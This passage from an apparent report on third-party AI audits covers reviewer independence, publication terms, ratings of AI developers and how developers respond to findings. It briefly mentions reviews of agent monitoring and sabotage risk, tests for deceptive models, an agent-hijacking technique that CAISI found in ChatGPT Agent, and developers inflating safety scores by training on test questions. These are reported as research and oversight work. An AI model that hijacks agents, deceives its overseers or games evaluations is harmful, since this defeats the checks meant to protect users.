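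Gujarat already had rules that looked strict. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year and had to renew its certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

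Buyers of AI audits can apply the same test. A firm that offers an AAL-1 audit for $50,000, a sixth of Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate, is probably leaving out most of the work.

Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half the plants in a reformed scheme with four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- **Pooled pay.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
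- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at plants outside the scheme, without warning the auditors that they might. For fine particles from boilers, the ordinary auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, 29% of the ordinary auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying, compared with about 5% in the reformed scheme.

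Some firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firms reported more truthfully under the new terms, so the improvement did not come simply from honest auditors moving to the better-paid scheme. The plants responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The trial can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the scheme got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor. Without assignment, an auditor who wanted to be rehired would still gain from a reputation for leniency. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements will skip them. The researchers also found some non-randomised evidence that paying auditors for accuracy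 helped by itself.

These results apply only partly to AI. A second team can repeat a pollution reading ten days later and get something close to the right answer, but no instrument can measure whether a risk is "very low". Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to choose from, and more of them volunteered for the scheme than it needed. And many AI evaluators are non-profits with a reputation to protect, so they may already be more honest than firms selling cut-price audits. The trial gives good reason to expect that how reviewers are chosen and paid affects AI reviews, but it doesn't show by how much.

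### Ratings that the borrower pays for

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of this conflict of interest. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one agency that judged the same kind of complex debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that the same companies received from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers seemed to have more business at stake.

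Neither study was a randomised trial, so other differences between the teams or agencies could explain part of the results. But the results were in the same direction as those in Gujarat, and they came from a field where reviewers make forecasts instead of taking instrument readings.

Borrowers can also shop for ratings, and Scholl warns that AI developers might do the same. If a borrower pays only for the rating it decides to use, an agency that gives an unwelcome rating earns nothing. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required payment upfront. This protects the agency's fee, but a client can still ask several agencies and publish the highest rating.

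### What the contracts allow

Publication terms have varied widely, even for the same reviewer in the same year.

| Review | Developer's power over the public report | What the reviewer may say about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report, March 2026 | Redact or block it | That a review is under way, and whether Anthropic redacted anything |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Approve the use of its own non-public information, or leave silently beforehand | Which redactions METR thinks are important |
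| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | Limit it to a broad summary, and redact that | Not which passages OpenAI removed, according to The Straits Times |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Request redaction of confidential information | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

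METR made only one change at Anthropic's request in March, rewording a minor point that revealed too much about how Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic could have blocked the whole review. METR wants future agreements to limit companies to redactions.

Anthropic didn't block METR's next review either, although METR found the evidence inadequate, so the company doesn't seem to use its veto to suppress criticism. But a veto can affect a report even if it is never used, because reviewers who have spent two months on a draft have good reason to leave out a sentence that might get it blocked.

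No company had the right to approve the Frontier Risk Report. METR sent the participants a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR admits that its need for good working relationships still affected the project. This need was one reason METR offered companies a silent exit, and METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment. Leaving out weak claims is good practice as long as the reviewer also leaves out weak claims that flatter the company.

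Press accounts of the November agreements seem to conflict on whether OpenAI can keep unfavourable findings from the public. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relies on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because it might be unfavourable. Mother Jones stresses that OpenAI can withhold information and has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

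Both accounts are largely right, because they emphasise different terms. OpenAI can refuse to show Apollo something on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", as Apollo put it in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz. Apollo can therefore publish a damaging conclusion, but may have to leave out the evidence that would convince a sceptic.

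Some unfavourable findings may still remain private. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody deleted the logs of a troubling training run. Without the logs, Apollo may have no independent proof. If OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

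The restriction in Transluce's agreement is broader. If a test fails to detect deception in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, Transluce can't publish that result, however important it is. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so its members may know about serious problems that the public report leaves out.

### What a clean report or a silence is worth

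A calculation shows how much these terms matter. Suppose that 20% of developers' claims are wrong, and that a reviewer catches 70% of the wrong claims and mistakenly faults 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 200 are wrong, and the reviewer catches 140 of them and misses 60. The reviewer also faults 40 of the 800 sound claims and passes the other 760.

An honest reviewer therefore issues 820 clean reports, of which 60 are mistaken. A reader who sees a clean report can lower their estimate of the chance that the claim is wrong from 20% to about 7%.

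| Arrangement | Clean reports | Wrong claims among them | Chance that a clean report is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer publishes everything | 820 | 60 | 7% |
| The reviewer softens half of its adverse opinions to clean ones | 910 | 130 | 14% |
| The developer gets three reviews and publishes the best | 931 | 131 | 14% |
| The developer blocks every adverse report | 820 | 60 | 7% |

Softening half of the adverse opinions doubles the chance that a clean report is wrong. Shopping among three reviewers does about as much damage if their mistakes are independent, because a wrong claim then has a 66% chance of getting past at least one of them.

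A veto removes only adverse reports, so the clean ones are as reliable as before. Of the 180 missing reports, 140 are about claims that are wrong, so readers who know that a review took place but see no report can put the chance that the claim is wrong at 78%. For these readers, an open veto does less harm than a private negotiation that turns an adverse report into a clean one.

But the silence is informative only if readers know about the review. Suppose developers commission reviews of one claim in ten and don't announce them. Readers then can't tell whether a claim without a published report was never reviewed or had its report blocked. The chance that such a claim is wrong is only about 21%, hardly more than before.

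Reviews can also go unpublished for innocent reasons, such as illness or a lack of money. If this happens to one announced review in ten, regardless of what the reviewer found, the chance that the claim under review is wrong when no report appears is 56% instead of 78%. An announcement should therefore give the scope and the expected publication date, and the reviewer should be free to say why a report is late.

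METR's right to say that it was reviewing Anthropic's report was therefore useful to readers. Transluce published its terms weeks before starting work, so readers will notice if no report appears. The Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, allowed companies to withdraw silently, so readers would not have known if one had.

### Who pays the evaluators

Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its project, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. METR has said it took no payment for its work on OpenAI. The Hugging Face investigators accepted free computing credits, but only to analyse OpenAI's own records, so the credits would have given them little incentive to favour OpenAI.

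OpenAI pays some of its other outside testers. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* discusses their confidentiality and publication terms. According to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures, testers receive either money or subsidised computing, and the amount never depends on whether the results are favourable.

A fee that doesn't depend on the result can still influence a tester who hopes for another contract. Suppose a developer pays a testing firm $500,000 a year, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 40%. The harsh report would cost the firm an expected $150,000 in revenue in the following year alone. A firm with twenty such clients can afford that more easily than a firm with two, but only a handful of developers build the most advanced models.

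Evaluators that refuse fees depend on donors instead. A donor may own shares in one of the developers, or may give money out of fear of AI and welcome alarming results. These conflicts could arise at AVERI, Brundage's non-profit, as much as at METR. Evaluators could publish the names of their largest donors and any stake those donors have in an AI company. Evaluators that refuse fees also still depend on developers for access, which donors can't supply.

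### Employees who talk to reviewers

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual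 property, and he denies having shared any.

OpenAI rejects these accounts. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the dismissals. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what else the researchers did.

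Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, and each side may be partly right. An employee whose job is to help an investigator could still hand over something that company rules forbid. Whoever is right, a dismissal without a public explanation can discourage the remaining staff. Engineers who don't know why their colleagues were dismissed will probably tell the next assessor less than they are allowed to. The three researchers warned OpenAI's safety leadership of this effect in an open letter. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and would keep working with outside evaluators.

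The November agreements may add to the caution. According to NPR, if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore can't discuss a serious concern with Apollo without the company's knowledge. The report may contain fewer statements from staff as a result, and readers won't be able to tell whether staff had nothing to add or were afraid to speak.

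Developers have good reason to prevent leaks, but they could do so in ways that interfere less with the review. Before an assessment starts, the company could give staff a written list of information they must not share and promise not to punish them for discussing anything else. Assessors could take confidential complaints directly to the board's safety committee, where Transluce can already raise its own disagreements.

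### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedies don't require anyone new. Reviewers can announce their reviews, publish their terms, and list the access they requested but didn't get. Transluce plans to report its working conditions under the evaluators' AEF-1 standard. These steps help readers judge how far to trust a report, but they don't make a dependent reviewer independent.

**Pooled funding** would separate the reviewer's income from the company under review. By the earlier estimate, outside review of five developers might cost around $18 million a year, or $3.6 million each if split equally, which is a small sum for these companies. But if the developers control the fund by appointing its managers, they can still act together to favour gentle reviewers.

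Having a third party assign reviewers would stop developers from choosing their own. But with so few qualified people, random assignment could send a virologist to check a company's network security, or someone who used to work for a rival. It would be more practical for the third party to propose three suitable teams, let the developer reject one for stated reasons, and then choose between the other two itself.

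**Back-checks** can be cheap because a second team repeats only a sample of the work. If a review costs $1 million and repeating a tenth of it costs $100,000, back-checking one review in five adds only 2% to the total cost. A reviewer who softens one report then has a 20% chance of facing a check, and a reviewer who softens five has a 67% chance of facing at least one. Back-checks work better on facts, such as incident counts or test scores, than on judgments about whether safeguards are adequate. Each check also exposes the developer's secrets to more people, although the second team could work on the same secure devices as the first.

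**An overseer of auditors** could punish reviewers whose work fails such checks. Duflo and colleagues recount that in 2002 the United States created a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but the law didn't require it. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation alone would have achieved little, since auditors there filed false reports despite the three-year limit. In AI, each new reviewer would also need months to learn a developer's systems. An overseer would have to compete with evaluators and developers for the same small group of skilled people.

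**A safe harbour** is a promise not to sue or otherwise punish researchers who test a product in good faith, so they don't need an invitation. A 2023 version of OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* makes this promise to people who look for security flaws. They must keep any flaw secret until OpenAI allows them to disclose it, which the company aims to do within 90 days. This gives OpenAI time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it, but also lets it control publication. Researchers would be more independent if permission came automatically after 90 days, with extensions only for dangerous flaws that OpenAI was still fixing. A safe harbour also can't help anyone examine a model that the developer hasn't released.

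Reviewers may also lose access under stricter terms, since developers can refuse a voluntary review. In the worked example, if reviewers soften half of their adverse opinions under lenient terms, the public would still learn about 70 of the 200 wrong claims. Strict terms would expose 140 if every developer accepted them, but only 70 if half refused and the refusing developers' claims were no worse than the others'. If the developers with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse, strict terms would expose fewer than 70.

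Reviewers have a reasonable case for accepting imperfect terms in a new and voluntary field, as METR did in its first assessment of four companies. But a report that finds no problems is more reliable when the review was done under strict terms, and readers can treat a developer's open refusal of those terms as a warning. An insurer pricing one developer's risk may prefer five strict reviews and five known refusals to ten reviews that might have been softened. Reviewers who accept weaker terms should at least insist on the right to say so publicly.

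## Reporting findings in a form others can use

Even an honest, competent reviewer can write a report that few people can use because it is too long, too hedged or too heavily redacted. METR's report on four developers is more than 300 pages long, and OpenAI's customers can read only a broad summary of the problems outsiders found with its monitoring. In March 2026 METR called the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". That judgment is reasonable, but an insurer setting a price would still have to guess how low the risk is.

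### What a usable report states

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. To act on a report, a reader needs to find six things in it:

- the exact claim, in the developer's own words, with the version of the model and the dates of the check
- the access the reviewers had, including anything they asked for and didn't get
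- the standard they applied
- their opinion, and how confident they are in it
- what the public version leaves out, and whether it affected the opinion
- the events that would make the opinion lapse

If a report gives no version number, a sales team can quote a review of last year's model to sell this year's. If it names no standard, readers can interpret "adequate" however they like. If it doesn't list the requests the developer refused, readers can mistake a shallow review for a thorough one.

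Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails, which could happen within days. A PDF saved on a customer's computer won't show that a finding has lapsed, so the auditor would have to keep a public page showing which findings are still valid, and customers would have to check it.

They expect boards and executives, and sometimes regulators, to see the full report while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. This is safest if both versions give the opinion in the same words. A customer who reads the short version will then miss some of the evidence, but won't get a milder conclusion than the board does.

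### A half-page example

Suppose an auditor has checked a claim about bioweapon filters by Larkfield, an invented developer. Half a page is enough to report the result:

| Item | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | Larkfield's filters "block at least 95% of requests for help with biological weapons, on every route by which customers reach the model". |
| Version and dates | Larkfield 3.2 with version 8 of the filters, from 1 to 31 March. |
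| Access | The model with its filters on, a list of access routes, traffic and filter logs for March, and two engineers. Larkfield refused to show us the filters' code, so we can't explain why some requests got through. |
| Standard | Larkfield's own safety framework, which sets the 95% figure. We did not assess whether 95% is enough. |
| Opinion | The claim is correct except for one route. Traffic through a reseller, about 2% of the total, bypassed the filters all month. |
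| Confidence | Moderate. On the other routes, the filters blocked 582 of 600 requests written by two biologists, so the true rate for such requests is probably between 95% and 98%. We did not test disguised requests, and would have missed a route that was absent from both the list and the logs. |
| Withheld | The reseller's name and the 18 requests that got through. Neither affects our opinion. |
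| Lapses | When Larkfield changes the model or filters or adds a route, and on 30 September at the latest. |

A hospital that buys directly from Larkfield can see that the exception doesn't affect its own traffic. An insurer can refuse to cover the reseller's customers until Larkfield fixes the problem. A regulator can see that nobody has yet judged whether blocking 95% is good enough.

### Opinions, grades, scores and narratives

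Larkfield's auditor gave what accountants call a **qualified opinion**, meaning that the claim holds except for a significant but contained problem. Financial auditors can also give an unmodified opinion (the accounts are fair), an adverse one (widespread problems make the accounts as a whole misleading) or a disclaimer (the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to say). With only four options, auditors have to decide, and readers can compare thousands of companies. But someone who knows only that Larkfield's opinion was "qualified" can't tell whether the exception concerns a small reseller or the company's main product.

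**Graded claims** keep such differences visible. METR rates each claim in a risk report separately. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) proposes something similar, with seven criteria, 21 indicators and six possible grades. Larkfield would get a good grade for how many requests its filters block and a bad one for coverage, but the reader would still have to work out how much the bad grade matters.

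A single score can hide the problem. If dangerous requests were spread evenly across all routes, Larkfield's filters would cover 98% of them and block 97% of those, or about 95% overall. That figure meets the company's target, yet an attacker who knows about the reseller can get past the filters every time.

A **narrative** can explain all this, but it takes longer to read and is hard to compare with a narrative about another company. Its tone may also influence readers more than its evidence does.

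A report would serve most readers best if it opened with an opinion, followed by graded claims and a short narrative about any exception. Financial audit has moved in this direction. For financial years ending in December 2016 or later, international standards have required auditors of listed companies to follow their opinion with a description of the matters that needed the most attention in the audit.

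### The expectation gap

Readers often take an auditor's opinion to mean more than it does, a problem accountants call the *expectation gap*. In *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993), Brenda Porter measured a broad version of it in New Zealand, comparing what people expected of auditors with what they thought auditors delivered. She attributed 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations, such as a guarantee that accounts are completely accurate. Another 50% came from duties that people could reasonably expect but that the law and professional standards didn't impose. The remaining 16% came from auditors doing their existing duties badly.

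Clearer writing mainly helps to correct unreasonable expectations. If customers reasonably expect an AI audit to cover models that a company uses internally, but the contract covers only released ones, they will learn from a well-written summary that the audit is too narrow. Meeting their expectations would take a broader audit.

Explanations also help only those who read them. American auditors lengthened their standard report in 1988, partly to explain what an audit involves. Gray, Turner and colleagues later held focus groups with bankers, analysts, investors and others for *Perceptions and Misperceptions Regarding the Unqualified Auditor's Report* (2011). Users valued the audit but mostly didn't read the report. They checked whether the opinion was clean and who had signed it.

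Some readers of AI ratings similarly infer more than the ratings support. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, begins by saying that independent experts consider Anthropic the safest AI company in the world. The experts had given it a C+, the highest grade among nine companies, for a mixture of policies, disclosures and test results. By contrast, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in production.

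An auditor can look for such misunderstandings before publishing. Larkfield's auditor could give the draft summary to ten insurance underwriters and ask them whether it covers the reseller and whether anyone tested disguised requests. If three of them get an answer wrong, the auditor should rewrite the summary.

### Three ratings of AI developers

Ratings condense findings more than audit summaries do, because they compare whole companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores how much companies disclose about their main models. The index began at Stanford in 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), produced for the research non-profit SaferAI, scores companies' written safety policies. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with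 large-scale risks, grades safety practices more broadly.

| Rating | What it covers | Who scores | Results | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index, December 2025 | 13 companies on 100 indicators, for a score out of 100 | University researchers | IBM 95; xAI and Midjourney 14; average 40 | Disclosure |
| SaferAI's 2025 paper | 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, for a score from 0% to 100% | SaferAI's own staff | Anthropic 34%; OpenAI 33%; Cohere 8%; median 18% | Written policy |
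| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 9 companies on 37 indicators, with letter grades in six areas | Seven outside experts | Anthropic C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F | A mixture of disclosure, policy and test results |

**The Transparency Index** rewards companies for publishing information about topics such as training data, computing power, testing and use. Most of the companies submitted their own reports. For six others, Wan and colleagues gathered the information, using AI agents to search and people to check the results.

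The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers changed the set of companies and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, made several indicators harder to satisfy. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

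A high transparency score doesn't mean a model is safe, since a developer could earn points by publishing alarming test results in full. DeepSeek, which fails the AI Safety Index, is in the same middle group for transparency as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A very low score is still useful to a buyer, because it shows that the developer has disclosed little to assess. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney share nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

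SaferAI's ratings cover only what companies promise in their safety frameworks. They give equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first and two others reviewed the scores. SaferAI publishes quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them.

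The scores are low partly because the benchmark, borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, is demanding. But the companies could improve by adopting practices their peers already use. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 51%.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can score well and then break its promises. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a system card. A company can also get credit for setting a danger threshold that is much too high. SaferAI discloses that it has a conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The paper scored Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which Anthropic has since rewritten. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

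**The AI Safety Index** combines companies' promises, disclosures and survey answers with benchmark results and incident records. Reviewers grade the areas they know and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute then averages the grades. The institute admits that it can't verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

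Some of the indicators reflect the institute's own views and interests. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, which four of the nine didn't. Another records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A very careful developer could still lose credit on both.

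The letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's average was 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. Assuming five reviewers graded each area, OpenAI would have reached a C+ if two of them had each raised one grade by one step. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

None of these ratings mainly measures how models behave. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that comes closer, because it compares what leading models do when they act as autonomous agents. The differences were large, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst. A buyer choosing a model for an agent would probably learn more from this comparison than from a grade for corporate governance. But tests of behaviour can't show whether a company would notice an incident or report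 it.

### Why ratings disagree

Investors have had the same difficulty with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major raters and found that their scores had an average correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99.

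Berg and colleagues traced the disagreement to three sources:

- *Scope:* raters count different things. One includes lobbying, for example, and another leaves it out.
- *Measurement:* raters judge the same thing by different evidence, such as staff turnover or lawsuits as a sign of how a company treats its workers.
- *Weight:* raters disagree about how much each thing matters.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Raters who thought well of a company overall tended to score it higher on each separate topic, which was part of the measurement problem. Reviewers of AI developers could easily do the same, since they know which company they are grading.

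Two assessments of AI developers' safety frameworks ranked Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders. SaferAI scored Meta's framework slightly higher, at 21% to Google DeepMind's 20%, while the AI Safety Index gave Google DeepMind's a C and Meta's a C-. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, had borrowed SaferAI's indicators for this area, so differences in scope explain little of the disagreement.

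Different weighting alone could explain the reversal. In SaferAI's scores, Google DeepMind led Meta on safeguards by 27% to 20%, while Meta led in the other three areas. If safeguards counted for 35% of the total instead of 25%, and the other areas shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would have the higher total. The institute's reviewers were free to weight the areas this way.

Differences in measurement probably mattered too. Stelling and colleagues credited Meta with more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, and marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which other experts might accept. The institute also collected evidence until June 2026 and credited Google DeepMind with an updated framework, so the two groups may have read different versions.

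Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is much larger in the overall grades, at 2.01 to 1.32. The difference in scope between the two ratings matters more here, because the institute also counts things like external testing, safety research and the treatment of whistleblowers. A customer who wants to know which company has made firmer promises should use SaferAI's scores, and one who cares about testing should use the institute's risk assessment grade. An average of the two ratings would not help either customer.

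### Whether simple grades change behaviour

The best-known evidence that simple grades work comes from restaurants. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grades of A, B or C for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that inspection scores rose by about 5%. Revenue went up by nearly 6% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

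The last result has not held up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader used better data on illness and found the same apparent effect in other southern counties that had not changed their grading. They point out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced grades, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway.

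Their re-examination was about illness, so there is still evidence that grades influence customers and inspection scores. But higher scores don't necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. Daniel Ho found in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and that a New York restaurant's score poorly predicted its next one. AI ratings could likewise change what companies publish and what customers buy without making any model safer.

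AI companies respond to scores. When the Transparency Index team asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher. The five large developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

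The usual objection is that companies will work to the score and neglect whatever it leaves out. How much harm this does depends on what the score measures. If a company publishes its energy use just to gain a point, the public still learns something useful. But changing "may" to "will" in a safety framework also gains points, and it takes little effort unless somebody checks whether the company keeps the promise. A developer can also improve its result on a safety test without improving the model, by training it on the test's questions. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

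Raters can make this harder by changing their indicators, but that also makes it harder to compare results across years. SaferAI keeps its method fixed to track progress, while the Transparency Index changed many of its indicators in 2025. A rater could get some of both benefits by replacing only a few indicators in each edition and reporting separate totals for the old and new ones.

### Journalists and specialist writers

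The full AI Safety Index is well over a hundred pages long. The Future of Life Institute also publishes a two-page version, but many people will know the index only from what a journalist or commentator wrote about it.

These writers can publish quickly. Mowshowitz wrote two posts about Anthropic's rewritten policy within days of each other, while SaferAI's paper still scored the previous version. Such writers can also be blunter than a reviewer who needs the company's cooperation. Mowshowitz wrote that the rewrite "broke promises that many people relied upon".

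But working quickly can lead to mistakes. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a syndicated story from the news agency AFP, covered the July 2026 index on the day it came out but swapped two companies' ranks. It put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. In the institute's own table, Z.ai is fifth with a score of 0.88, a D-, and DeepSeek is eighth with 0.47, a failing grade.

A careful reader could have spotted the error without opening the index, because the same story puts xAI seventh, "just ahead of China's DeepSeek". NDTV notes that its staff did not edit the text, so other outlets that take the same feed may have repeated the mistake. Fast reporting can avoid such errors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was published the same day, and its rankings match the table.

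The AFP story also includes a response from Mistral, which had not answered the institute's survey. Mistral told AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, and readers can weigh that reply against the grade.

Selective emphasis is harder to detect than a wrong number because every sentence may be accurate. Krishan based his headline on a reported link between Anthropic and a military strike, a subject covered by one of the 37 indicators. The reviewers did criticise Anthropic's military work, but someone who read only the headline would learn nothing about the other 36 indicators.

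A reader who plans to act on a figure from a news story should look it up in the original, which takes a minute or two with a two-page summary. Reviewers can also make errors less likely. The institute's table lists the companies in order but doesn't number them, so readers have to count columns to find out which came fifth. The institute could print the full ranking in a sentence that reporters can copy, and add a second on what the grades don't measure.

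## Getting developers to act on what reviewers find

An AI developer can usually ignore an outside reviewer's findings without breaking any law. In November 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in which Stephen Casper and three co-authors measured how often developers respond publicly to such findings.

### How often developers respond in public

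The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning that a test had revealed a possible hazard in an identifiable model or developer, judged by the developers' own safety frameworks. They then looked for a specific and proportionate company response to each of the 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk. They found none for 154 of them (86%).

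Under this definition, a finding has a documented response only if the developer has made a specific change, such as retraining the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and has publicly credited the finding. Suppose a university team shows that a model explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium when asked in Welsh. If the developer says only, in its next system card, that it has improved its safeguards in less common languages, the team's finding has no documented response.

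Developers documented responses to 25 of the 179 findings, but they may have acted on some of the other 86% without saying so. If they dealt with 65 of those 154, or 42%, they acted on more than half of all the findings. This is plausible because developers may not want to advertise a flaw or tell attackers how they fixed it. The count can also leave out some of the testers' best work, since a flaw that a developer fixes before release may never appear in a public report.

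A developer may also have good reason to change nothing, because reviewers make mistakes. But a convincing public rebuttal doesn't seem to count under this definition, because it isn't a mitigation. Even findings of significant risk differ in importance. If a developer fixes the one flaw useful to a novice and leaves nine that help only experts, its response rate is 10%, though it may have removed most of the danger.

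Other errors could make developers look better than they are. The definition requires a company to announce a change, but doesn't require anyone to check that it worked.

The 86% is therefore weak evidence about how many hazards remain, but much stronger evidence about what outsiders can find out, because a regulator or customer would have to ask the developer to learn what happened in those 154 cases. Governments did little more with the findings. The Belfer Center team found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings and only one case involved binding action.

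*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer involved with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations can do harm by moving the burden of proof away from companies. If a developer may release a model unless somebody proves it dangerous, every evaluator who looks for danger and finds none makes the release easier to defend. But lawmakers decide who bears that burden, and a regulator that required developers to prove safety would still need people who could test the proof. The essay's criticism applies best where no one has the power to act on a bad result.

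### Findings that changed a product

Developers have acted on outsiders' findings in some documented cases. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, the flaws gave an attacker control of the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day.

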